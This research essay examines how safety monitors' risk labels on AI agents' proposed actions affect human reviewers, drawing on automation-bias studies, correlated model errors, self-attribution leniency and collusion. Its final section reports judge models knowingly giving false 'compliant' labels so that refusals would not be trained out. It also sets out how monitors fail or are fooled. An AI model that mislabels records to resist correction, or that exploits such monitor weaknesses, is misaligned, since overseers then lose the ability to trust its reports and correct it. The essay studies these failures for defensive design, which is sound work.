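In the second study, the researchers added a summary and kept the long trace available beside it. The summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with citations, or a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart and 65% with the checklist. The displays came with different tasks, so the gap may partly reflect task difficulty. People's written explanations are perhaps more informative than these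 rates. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the process had looked reasonable, but a process can look reasonable even when one of its steps has failed.

The last study compared the ordinary trace with a new display that linked the checklist to the trace. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if it was unclear whether the agent had, or a red X if something contradicted it. These marks are the closest thing to a risk label in the three studies. Each person judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong.

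People judged 72.9% of the answers correctly with the ordinary trace and 77.1% with the new display, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not consider a meaningful improvement. The published averages imply that people found 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the whole gain came from two correct answers they had rejected with the ordinary trace.

They did find the errors faster, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they missed an error, they were more confident, at 4.82 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.64. With 11 missed errors per display, both differences are imprecise. The interval for the difference in speed includes zero, and the interval for confidence starts barely above zero.

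Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks contributed to the false confidence. The researchers had made the marks by hand from the agent's own trace, so a requirement got a check mark even if the trace wrongly stated that the agent had met it. Like the agent's description "Clean up the branch", the marks could repeat the agent's mistakes, but they looked more official. A separate monitor that looked at the real state of the system would avoid some of these mistakes. The participants were also judging finished answers, and people might read a proposal differently when their approval would cause the agent to act.

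The most direct comparison of labels with evidence comes from fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Google DeepMind asked people to judge whether AI-written sentences were accurate. A second AI searched the web and gave its own judgment. In ten experiments, the researchers varied how much of the second AI's work people saw. People relied on that AI too much when the display included its verdict, confidence and explanation. When they saw only the search results and quoted evidence, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong.

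The researchers then let the AI decide the sentences it was confident about and gave the other 280 of 1,918 to people. The combination was 89.3% accurate when people worked without assistance and 91.3% when they had the evidence, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. The evidence stopped helping as people gained practice, and the displays that pushed them toward an answer began to do harm. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also found that people who saw a model's two best answers gained 17.4 points where the model was right and had no reliable gain where it was wrong.

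The fact-checking result from Jain and colleagues is a reason for a monitor to show evidence instead of a verdict when its verdict is uncertain, but not a reason to hide the verdict in every case. Their study focused on sentences on which their AI did badly. The AI judged 60.5% of them correctly, while people working alone judged 71.3% correctly, so following the AI was usually a mistake. But on clearly dangerous commands, Anthropic's classifier did far better than the testers, and following its label would usually have helped them.

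### Comments on code changes

Programmers already receive a lot of automated advice when they submit a pull request, a set of code changes they want to add to a project. OpenAI runs a monitor that reads these changes and comments on them. According to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), the monitor comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments lead the author to change the code. On pull requests written by people, 53% of the monitor's comments lead to a change.

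Programmers evidently don't routinely dismiss this advice. But the figures come from the company itself and have no comparison group, and some programmers might have found the same problems unaided. An edit also doesn't prove that the fault was fixed. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that applying a suggestion, closing the discussion and fixing the fault are separate outcomes. It cites a deployment at the company Beko where 73.8% of automated comments were "resolved", and one at Google where programmers addressed 7.5% of all reviewers' comments by applying a model's suggested edit. These percentages count different events, so they don't show which system gives better advice.

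Uptake looks lower in public projects. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 discussions of code changes from 300 open-source projects. Programmers adopted 16.6% of AI agents' code suggestions and 56.5% of people's. Between 85% and 87% of the discussions that an agent started ended with its first comment. False alarms are one possible reason for the gap with OpenAI. Trębacz and colleagues let their monitor miss more problems so that a larger share of its comments would be right, because they expected programmers to bypass a tool that often raised false alarms. Part of the gap could also come from the way uptake was measured, since Zhong and colleagues counted adopted suggestions rather than edits that followed a comment.

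*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) also attributes poor results to noisy review comments. Among 3,109 pull requests, projects accepted 45.2% of those reviewed only by AI agents and 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. This is weak evidence that the comments themselves were at fault, because pull requests that no person reviewed were probably less wanted in the first place.

The form and timing of a comment also seem to matter. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) notes that comments are more likely to lead to changes if they are concise, include a piece of code and come when a programmer has asked for them. A risk label can be concise and include code, but the reviewer usually hasn't asked for it. A programmer can also take an afternoon to consider a comment on a pull request and rewrite the code, while a reviewer at an approval prompt usually has an idle agent waiting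 for a yes or a no. How often programmers act on comments is therefore a poor guide to how often reviewers would act on labels.

### What the better displays have in common

The ledger quotes the user's restriction in her own words, so she doesn't have to judge the action from memory. It shows the exact action as the monitor recorded it, and the system checks again if the arguments change after she approves. It states the combined effect of the action and the steps that led to it in one place. It also links each claim to evidence and marks where evidence is missing.

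Applied to the programmer with the unsaved billing edits, the principles might produce a prompt like this one (an invented example):

```
You asked:     "clean up the branch"
Will run:      git reset --hard
Effect:        erases your edits to 3 files; Git has no copy of them
Evidence:      git status, run by the monitor        [show files]
Not checked:   whether a backup exists outside Git

Do you want to proceed?    Yes / No
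```

With the prompt, she has to judge for herself whether she wanted this. Showing her request to "clean up" directly above the effect makes it easy to see that she didn't mean to erase her morning's work.

The evidence for the separate parts is uneven. In Hossain and colleagues' study, unsafe approvals fell from 55.0% to 43.3% when the exact arguments were shown. They fell to 32.5% when the user's instructions and the log were added, but because these were added together, either could account for most of the further drop. The stated consequence and the links to evidence were also added together, in the step whose effect is uncertain. HAT-Lab offers some indirect support for the links, since people made better use of a warning when they could check it with little effort.

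Support for showing the gaps comes mainly from participants' comments. One of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants preferred the checklist because it showed what the agent had failed to find, while the other summaries conveyed unwarranted confidence. Wu and colleagues take a similar precaution with Caper, where a language model makes the decision, by instructing the model not to treat the absence of an observed network connection as proof of safety. A person needs the same help, because a blank space on a prompt can mean either that the monitor found nothing or that it didn't check.

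A "HIGH RISK" label at the top of the invented prompt might lead a reviewer at her fifty-first prompt to read the lines below it, or she might read only the label. An experiment could test which happens by giving reviewers mostly harmless proposals and showing some of them the evidence alone and others the same evidence with the label.

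## What happens when the reviewer trusts a wrong or missing label?

A reviewer who reads only the label repeats the monitor's mistakes. She makes an omission error when she approves a dangerous action because the monitor did not flag it. She makes a commission error when she follows a wrong label, usually by refusing a safe action. Both terms come from research on aircraft cockpits, in which psychologists call the tendency to make these errors automation bias.

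Omission errors usually do more harm than commission errors. If the monitor misses a `git reset --hard` and the programmer approves it, she loses a morning's edits. If the monitor falsely flags a test run and she refuses it, the agent tries something else or she approves the run a minute later. Refusing can also do harm, such as when it stops an agent from rolling back a broken release during an outage. Approving a harmful action because of a wrong "low risk" label is a commission error, but it does the same damage as a miss.

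### Compliance and reliance

Compliance means responding to a flag, and reliance means relaxing when there is none. A reviewer can show strong compliance but weak reliance, or the reverse, because different experiences shape the two.

False alarms reduce compliance. Each time the programmer stops for a flagged reset and finds that she had no uncommitted edits, she has less reason to stop for the next flag. This will happen often, since most flags are false when danger is rare. Reliance grows with the monitor's good record. After months of approving unflagged commands without trouble, she sees little point in reading them. The record may overstate the monitor's accuracy, because some misses do no visible harm.

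For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from security operations centers, which watch companies' networks for attacks. False alarms dominate their conventional work. As they hand more of it to language models, they worry more about missing attacks because they relied on the model. These are opinions, not error rates, but they suggest that a tool can ease the burden of false alarms and also lead people to miss attacks.

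A reviewer can reasonably spend less time on proposals that the monitor doesn't flag. At the error rates Anthropic published for its classifier at launch, an unflagged proposal carries about a sixth of the average risk when danger is rare. But she overrelies on the monitor if she skips a check that she would do better than the monitor, such as comparing the command with what she meant by "clean up".

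### When labels help overall

Whether labels help depends on how the reviewer responds to flags and to their absence:

```
catch rate = m·h1 + (1 − m)·h0
```

Here *m* is the share of dangerous proposals that the monitor flags, *h1* is the share of flagged dangers that the reviewer refuses, and *h0* is the share of unflagged dangers that she refuses. Suppose that *h1* is 0.7, *h0* is 0.1, and she would refuse 0.3 of all dangerous proposals without labels. With these assumed values, she refuses 0.1 + 0.6*m* of dangerous proposals when she has labels, so labels help only if *m* is above one third.

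Anthropic's classifier caught 83% of real overeager actions at launch, and Ji and colleagues found that it stopped 19% of the dangerous actions in their test. With *m* at 0.83 and, rounding up, 0.2, the formula gives:

```
0.83 × 0.7 + 0.17 × 0.1 = 0.60
0.20 × 0.7 + 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.22
```

The same reviewer does twice as well with the better monitor's labels as with no labels, but the poor monitor's labels make her do worse than having none. This loss comes entirely from her reading unflagged proposals less carefully because she trusts the labels. If she read those proposals as carefully as before, *h0* would stay at 0.3 and even a poor monitor would help a little.

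A monitor that catches more overeager actions can also lower the combined catch rate. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier alone catches about 93% of overeager actions but raises about 20 times as many false alarms as both stages together. If those false alarms reduced *h1* from 0.7 to 0.5, the combined catch rate would be 0.47 instead of 0.60.

The formula doesn't show that the dangers a monitor misses may also be harder for people to catch, which would limit the harm from overreliance. This was true of Anthropic's paid testers. Without labels, they refused only six of the commands that the classifier missed, so even if labels had made them approve every unflagged command, they would have lost only six refusals. Refusing six more of the flagged commands would have made up for that.

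A programmer who knows what she asked for may lose much more by trusting a missing label. Suppose that, without a monitor, she would refuse 40% of the dangerous actions in a set like Ji and colleagues', where the danger lay in going beyond the user's request. If she relied on a monitor that catches 19% and so refused only 10% of the rest, she would refuse at most 27% overall, even if she refused every dangerous action it flagged.

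### Evidence from flight simulators

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured how an imperfect automated aid affected 80 students in a simple flight simulator. According to Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on the same experiment, the students kept a moving target centered with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their plane passed a marked point on a map, and watched a set of gauges for readings in the red zone. Half of them had the aid, which announced these events and told them what to do.

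The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on 6 others. The researchers told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right, so anyone who checked them could catch every mistake.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3%. Those with the aid also followed 65% of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. But the aid was right about the other 88 events, and students who had it responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall (88.7 on average, against 83.7). A good aid can be worth having even if people check much less once they have it.

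On average, the students thought the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They still relied on it too much, so people can over-rely on a tool without overestimating its reliability.

Another of Skitka's studies suggests that people follow wrong instructions because they don't look at the contrary evidence. Seventy students imagined an emergency in which a computer indicated a problem with one engine and the gauges indicated a problem with the other. The question stated how reliable each source was, and the students usually chose the more reliable one, with no general preference for the computer. The question made everyone read both sources, which a busy pilot might not do. This is another reason for an approval prompt to show the evidence next to the risk level.

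Professional pilots make these errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The same pilots said afterwards that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that pilots also tended to "remember" expected signs that had not been present. A reviewer who is asked whether they checked a command can therefore give a sincere but wrong answer.

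The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to approving agent actions. The students caught 97% of the critical events without the aid, because a gauge in the red zone is easy to read, so their detection rate could fall much further than that of Anthropic's testers. They also had to steer at the same time and had only ten seconds to react to a gauge. An agent waits for an answer, so a reviewer can't overlook a proposal in the same way, although she can click "Yes" without reading it.

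### Evidence from mammograms

Reading mammograms is closer to approving proposals. A trained person decides on one case at a time, and software marks suspicious areas, often wrongly. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, assembled 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer, on which the software did unusually badly. Twenty readers saw its marks, and 19 other readers judged the same cases without them. The table shows how often they recalled the patients with cancer for more tests:

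| What the software did | Number of cancers | Recalled with the software | Recalled without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| All cancers | 30 | 52% | 68% |

The gap was largest where the software marked nothing, as we would expect if readers took the lack of a mark as reassurance. But the researchers added the second group only after the first had done surprisingly badly, so they could not assign readers to groups at random. The readers with the software also recalled slightly fewer healthy patients, though that difference could be chance. They may have been more reluctant to recall anyone, which a rough signal detection calculation suggests would explain nearly half of the overall gap. Experienced readers judged six of the cancers practically invisible. Without those six, the rates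 for unmarked cancers were 33% and 54%.

The row for marks in the wrong place describes a problem that a simple count of flags would miss, because the monitor does flag the proposal but marks the wrong part of it. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports on a different study of eye movements, in which radiologists spent more time on the areas an AI had flagged and less on the rest of the breast. An annotation on a long command could shift a reviewer's attention in the same way. If the monitor highlights a file deletion at the start, the reviewer may study the deletion, decide it is fine and overlook a dangerous upload at the end that the monitor didn't mark.

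Some readers in Alberdi and colleagues' study did not notice how badly the software was doing. Of the ten who filled in a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the usual share of cancers, and five found it more useful than in an earlier trial because it had made fewer distracting marks. Users might likewise be pleased with a monitor that breaks and stops giving warnings, because it distracts them less.

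A 2026 experiment at the University of Nottingham found a similar drop with a current AI tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers judged 60 cases without AI and then with it six weeks later. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the share the median reader caught fell from 71% to 39%. Of the healthy cases that the AI falsely marked, the readers correctly cleared 39%, up from 21%. They seem to have dismissed many false marks but relied heavily on the absence of marks. Because everyone read without AI first, some other change between the rounds may also have made them less willing to recall patients.

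Cameras recorded where the readers looked. On the missed cancers, they fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it. Such a small change is unlikely to explain a drop of 32 percentage points by itself. Another explanation, suggested earlier by Alberdi and colleagues, is that a reader notices something ambiguous and then decides it is harmless because the software did not mark it. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* gives this some support. It reports an experiment in which people more often mistook cancers for benign masses when a wrong mark was present. Other experiments from the same laboratory did not always find this effect.

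Better evidence in an approval prompt helps a reviewer who would otherwise not look, but it may not help one who sees an unfamiliar web address in a command and approves it anyway because they assume the monitor would have flagged a problem.

A risk level is more like a suggested diagnostic category than like a mark on an image. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how 27 radiologists responded to diagnostic categories suggested by an AI. The radiologists read ten mammograms with correct suggestions, then 40 more. The first ten gave the AI a good record, which encourages reliance. Physician's Weekly (2023) reports that radiologists at all levels of experience were prone to automation bias.

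Explanations may reduce automation bias. In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, Abbate, Penco and colleagues deliberately gave six radiologists some AI output that conflicted with the correct reading. The radiologists showed automation bias in 36.1% of these cases, and in about 17% when the AI also highlighted the parts of the image behind its output. The least experienced were the most susceptible. With only six radiologists, the exact rates are uncertain.

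These studies show that trained people can do worse with a tool that misses a danger than with no tool. They don't show how often this would happen to reviewers of agent actions. Half of the cases in Alberdi and colleagues' study were cancers. In real screening, visual search researcher Jeremy Wolfe assumes a rate of about 0.4%, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025). Readers who expect danger in half the cases probably look harder, with or without a tool. The mammogram readers were also judging images in their own specialty, so they are more like a programmer reviewing commands in her own repository than a tester who has never seen the code.

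### Evidence from language model suggestions

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports an experiment in which 46 paid participants received help from a language model, GPT-5-mini, on the questions where it was least confident. They saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Accuracy rose from 28.4% without this help to 38.3% with it, about the same as the model's own 37.7%.

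The 17.4-point gain mentioned earlier was on questions where the model's own answer was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers interpret this as overreliance and observed that participants anchored on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

This is weaker evidence of harm than the mammogram results, because wrong suggestions did not leave people worse off than they were without help, and some of the questions may have been too hard for them either way. The pattern still limits what labels can do. If people do better only when the model is right, they add little protection against its mistakes.

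The same study included a task close to overseeing an agent. People read records in which an agent did its assigned job and sometimes also completed a secret harmful task, and judged whether its behavior was suspicious. The majority answer from people working without assistance was right for 42.2% of the records, and the model was right for 57.8%. About two thirds of the records contained a harmful task, so answering "suspicious" every time would have been more accurate than either. The raters were not experts and were reading about other people's work, so a programmer might do better with her own agent.

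On this task and two others about deception, the model's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. If a monitor had the same weakness, adding "90% confident" to its labels would not help the reviewer decide when to check an action herself.

### Judging before seeing the label

One remedy is to hide the label until the reviewer has given a first answer. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* tested this with mammograms. Some participants saw the software's marks immediately. Others searched the image first, then saw the marks and could change their answer. Those who searched first missed fewer cancers overall and did not raise more false alarms.

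They did miss more of the cancers that the software had marked correctly, 11% compared with 6%. Such misses matter more with a good monitor, because it labels more of the dangers correctly. If the monitor catches 83% of dangers and the reviewer's detection rate on those falls by five percentage points, her rate on the remaining 17% must rise by just over 24 points to make up for it. If the monitor catches only 20%, a rise of just over one point is enough.

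The system has to enforce the order, so that the reviewer gives a first answer before seeing the monitor's label. The readers in Alberdi and colleagues' study were told to look at the films before the software's output, and they still did badly on the cancers the software missed. The system also can't ask for a first answer only when the monitor has flagged something, because the question would then reveal the flag.

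Asking reviewers for a first answer before showing each label would double the number of answers in a session with 50 prompts. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands, so many first answers would be an automatic "Yes". A company could instead ask for a first answer on a random sample of prompts. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* similarly recommends that radiologists record their impression before they see the AI's. Comparing first and final answers would show how often a label changes a reviewer's mind, and in which direction.

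### Stating what the monitor did not check

If the monitor lists what it has not checked, the reviewer has less reason to treat a missing label as approval. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. *Framing the fallibility* found that telling people that the software can make mistakes helps them detect cancers. But the students in the flight simulator also knew their aid could fail, and most still followed its wrong instructions.

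Skitka tried stronger reminders in a later experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Explaining omission and commission errors beforehand reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 out of 6 to 2.59, but not the number of unannounced events they missed. Telling students that they must verify each instruction, printing the word "Verify" beside it, or adding a second person made no reliable difference to either error. The experiment divided 96 crews, each a single student or a pair, among 12 combinations of conditions, so it could have missed modest effects.

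As with other warnings, a line that the reviewer can act on may work better than a general reminder. For example, a reviewer who reads "Not checked: the contents of `cleanup.py`" knows which file to open. No study described here tests such a line in an approval prompt.

The main drawback of listing what a monitor didn't check is clutter. A monitor always leaves many things unchecked, and people will stop noticing a list that is the same on every prompt. The list should therefore contain only gaps that could change the answer, such as an unread script or a missing part of the log. Even then, a monitor can report only the gaps its designers built it to detect, so the list will omit kinds of danger that nobody anticipated.

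### Planting dangerous proposals and wrong labels

A company can measure overreliance directly by planting test proposals among the real ones. It can do this safely by changing only the text on the screen, as in Anthropic's experiment. By varying the label as well, a company could estimate every quantity in the formula except *m*, which it can measure without reviewers:

| Planted proposal | What the reviewer sees | What her refusals measure |
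|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | A correct flag | *h1* |
| Dangerous | No flag, as if the monitor had missed it | *h0* |
| Dangerous | A prompt from a period with labels switched off | Her catch rate without labels |
| Safe | A false flag | Commission errors |

These measurements need a lot of prompts. If *h0* is about 0.1, a company needs roughly 140 planted misses to estimate it to within five percentage points. At one planted miss per 100 prompts, that takes about 14,000 prompts. A large team can collect that many, but one programmer would take far too long.

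The results could also overstate how well reviewers perform. Planting dangers makes danger more common, which by itself makes people more watchful, and reviewers may learn to recognize the fakes. They may also improve mainly at catching the kinds of danger the company plants most often, as in Becker and colleagues' experiments.

Planting wrong labels has its own drawbacks. A false flag wastes the reviewer's time and gives her another reason to ignore the next flag. A planted miss is useful for showing her that an unflagged action may be unsafe, but only if the system reveals the miss after she answers. The system should reveal it anyway, or she may believe that she approved a real deletion.

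It is unclear whether reviewers would rely on labels less if they saw more failures. In the flight simulator, students who estimated that the aid gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of the wrong ones (correlation −0.44). But careful students would both notice more wrong instructions and follow fewer, so the correlation doesn't show that seeing failures makes people careful.

Repeated tests could also reveal slow changes in a reviewer's skill. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI agents erodes the skills people need to oversee them. If so, a reviewer's catch rate without labels would fall over the years, and labels would seem to help more only because her own skills had declined. Mitchell and colleagues recommend training people to recognize fatigue and rotating them through the work.

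There is less evidence for using the test results to hold individual reviewers accountable. Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

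## Can the monitor and the agent fail together?

Suppose the agent proposes `git reset --hard` while the programmer still has uncommitted edits, and the monitor doesn't flag it. The monitor may have repeated the agent's mistake, for example by assuming that the programmer had already committed her work. When two checkers are wrong on the same cases more often than chance would predict, their errors are correlated. Or the monitor might have flagged the same command from another source, but judged this one leniently because it looked like the monitor's own work. The monitor could also have recognized the danger and deliberately let the command through, which would be collusion.

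The reviewer sees the same unflagged prompt in each case, but the remedies differ. For instance, judging the command in a fresh conversation can remove leniency, but it doesn't correct a false belief that both models picked up in training.

### What shared mistakes cost

Suppose the agent proposes something harmful in 1% of cases, or 100 times in 10,000 proposals. In a broad test, the monitor missed 10% of harms overall, but it misses 50% of the harms that it would have proposed itself in the agent's place. If the test contained hardly any harms of that kind, the number that reach the reviewer unflagged depends on their share, *s*, among the harms the agent really proposes:

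```
unflagged harms per 10,000 proposals = 100 × (0.1 × (1 − s) + 0.5 × s)
```

| Share of harms the monitor would also have proposed | Harms flagged | Harms unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 10 |
| 20% | 82 | 18 |
| 50% | 70 | 30 |
| 80% | 58 | 42 |
| 100% | 50 | 50 |

The monitor is the same in every row, and only its resemblance to the agent changes. The reviewer would have trouble noticing the difference, because the drop from 90 correct flags to 50 in the last row could look as if the agent had become safer.

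A miss rate measured in a test therefore applies only to that test's mix of harms. If the monitor misses half of the shared harms and 10% of all harms, shared harms make up at most 20% of the total. With an agent that shared more of the monitor's blind spots, the miss rate would rise above 10%.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published *s* for its own agent and monitor. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which models answer questions or grade answers.

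### Similar models make similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. This agreement was about 2 percentage points higher when the models came from the same company, but about 5 points higher for each standard deviation of extra accuracy in either model.

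This is only indirect evidence about monitors. A monitor that either flags a proposal or doesn't can miss a danger in only one way, by not flagging it, so the relevant measure is how often two models are wrong on the same cases.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, come closer to this with a measure built like kappa, in which the models' accuracy determines how much agreement to expect by chance. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The mistakes of more capable models were more alike. This worries the researchers because people will probably leave more of the checking to other models as mistakes become harder to find.

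A newer measurement suggests that changing the model family helps only a little. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a correlation of 0.53 between the errors of models from the same family and 0.46 between those of different families on a mix of benchmarks. On a harder benchmark, the two figures were 0.40 and 0.38. If two monitors each miss a share *p* of harms, and their misses have correlation *ρ*, both miss the same harm at this rate:

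```
both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)
```

If each monitor misses 10% of harms (*p* = 10%), two independent monitors would both miss 1%. With Chen's first pair of correlations, two monitors from the same family would both miss 5.8%, and two from different families would both miss 5.1%. Using different families therefore lowers the shared miss rate by only 0.7 percentage points and leaves it about five times as high as for independent monitors. The correlations come from exam questions, though, and may be quite different for shell commands.

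Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails. Chen gave 330 math problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and every model failed on the same 17 (5.2%), compared with the 2.3% predicted from the pairwise correlations. Seventeen problems is a small number, and some may have had wrong answers in the answer key, which would make the models look more alike than they are.

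Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and scored them against the majority of 100 human annotators. The formula for the number of independent votes that a panel of *k* models is worth is:

```
effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)
```

Nine models with an average correlation of 0.391 amount to 2.2 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The panel did no better than its best single member. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, but Kohli estimates that differences in difficulty explain only a small part of the shortfall. A risk label that says "three models agree this is safe" would therefore suggest stronger evidence of safety than the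 agreement provides.

### Leniency toward a model's own work

Models that grade other models' output, called judges, tend to favor text they wrote themselves. Goel and colleagues found that the preference extends to models that make similar mistakes. Without an answer key, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% for Llama-3.1-70B. Llama was more accurate, at 51% against 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions. Across nine judges, the link between similarity and higher marks remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

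Some of this may be correlated error rather than leniency, since a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is judging will mark the wrong answer as right. To isolate leniency, an experiment has to keep the action fixed and change only whose action it appears to be.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten models rated an action when a user presented it in a new conversation with how they rated it just after producing it, or in a later turn of the same conversation. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve a code patch that had followed a prompt injection when the patch appeared to be their own. In a simulated leak of confidential email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation and at 0 when the leak was its own earlier action.

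The bias was stronger for bad work. Khullar and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.99 when the model rated patches in a new conversation, 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same response. The bias depended on the patch's position in the conversation. Telling the model that it had written the patch had little effect, and longer reasoning did not reliably help.

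A developer could easily overlook this problem. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated another model's patches in the biased format, its score stayed at 0.99. A developer who tested the monitor on prepared examples would therefore find nothing wrong, even though the monitor would do worse on the agent's real actions. The scenarios were simple, so the size of the effect in long working sessions is unknown.

Moving the action to a new conversation mostly avoids the bias. OpenAI already does this with Codex's monitor by running it as a separate model call. In April 2026, the monitor used GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. But the same model in a new conversation still has any blind spots it acquired in training.

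*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites a test of 14 open models that missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking their own work, but caught the same errors when someone else presented them. It also describes a "blind-spot ceiling" on what repeated checks can achieve. If 5% of harms fall in a blind spot that every copy of the monitor shares, ten copies will still miss that 5%.

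### A second layer that believes the first

A monitor can also repeat a tool's mistake. Some designs run a static analyzer first and pass its findings to a language model. This may amount to only one check if the model accepts those findings as given. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested whether the model verifies them.

They wrote an analyzer for C and C++ and used pairs of functions, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw repaired. For some of the flawed functions, they replaced the analyzer's true notes with a false assurance that the missing safety check was there. For some of the repaired functions, they added a false warning that the check was missing. A careful reading of the function would have shown that either claim was false.

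The false assurances did more damage, lowering the share of flawed functions that deepseek-chat found from 75% with true notes to 64%. False alarms, by contrast, raised the share of repaired functions it correctly cleared from 67% to 79%. The alarms seem to have led the model to look for the safety check, which it then found. Liu and Gao repeated the comparison with seven more models, and false assurances lowered detection by 13 to 19 percentage points in four of them. Two models in the original group barely reacted to the notes, but they called most functions vulnerable whatever the notes claimed.

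This resembles what people do with a monitor that raises no flag: a report that all is well gives them no reason to look. How much it costs depends on how a system combines the two checks. Suppose the analyzer gives a false assurance for 20% of flaws and a correct warning for the rest, and the model behaves like deepseek-chat:

| How the system decides | Flaws missed |
|---|---|
| The model reads the analyzer's notes and gives the only verdict | 27.2% |
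| A warning from either one is enough, but the model reads the notes | 7.2% |
| A warning from either one is enough, and false assurances don't sway the model | 5.0% |

Most of the protection comes from letting the analyzer's warning take effect without the model's agreement. This causes more false alarms, because the model can no longer override the analyzer's mistaken warnings. Withholding the assurances from the model adds some further protection.

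Instructing the model to distrust assurances was less reliable than verifying each of the analyzer's claims in a separate call and then showing the model which ones had failed. One instruction worked well at first but failed on new functions. Checking the claims raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points on functions from 300 new pairs. A second model gained about half as much, and that gain could be due to chance.

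Liu and Gao made up the false notes, so the study doesn't show how often real analyzers give false assurances. The models judged isolated functions rather than an agent's commands.

### Collusion

A wrong verdict is collusion only if the monitor recognizes that the proposal is harmful, favors letting it through, and could have given the true verdict or declined to answer. An agent that relies on the monitor's help also needs a reason to expect it. Researchers have observed some of these elements in simulations, but it is still conjecture that a deployed monitor would combine them to pass an agent's harmful proposal.

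The closest evidence is an experiment in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). Judges read 18 records in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, such as an instruction to help maintain a system for surveilling citizens. They had to state whether the model had followed the instruction, and the right answer was always no. But the judges' prompt included a warning that the developer would use records labeled "non-compliant" to train such refusals out of future models.

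Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls under the original warning, but in only 3.3% when it was told instead that the developer would train against records labeled "compliant". If it had simply misread the records, it would have made about as many mistakes under both prompts. The five Claude judges gave wrong labels in 62% to 86% of calls under the original warning, and some acknowledged the refusal in their written reasoning before mislabeling it. The rates for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 ranged from 1% to 14%. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the companies by these rates, because the refusals they selected concerned matters that Claude models often treat as morally important.

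The experiment shows that a model can knowingly return a false label because of its consequences. It does not show collusion in a harmful act, since the judges were protecting a refusal they considered right and had no arrangement with the model they judged. Lynch and colleagues also searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so the percentages don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

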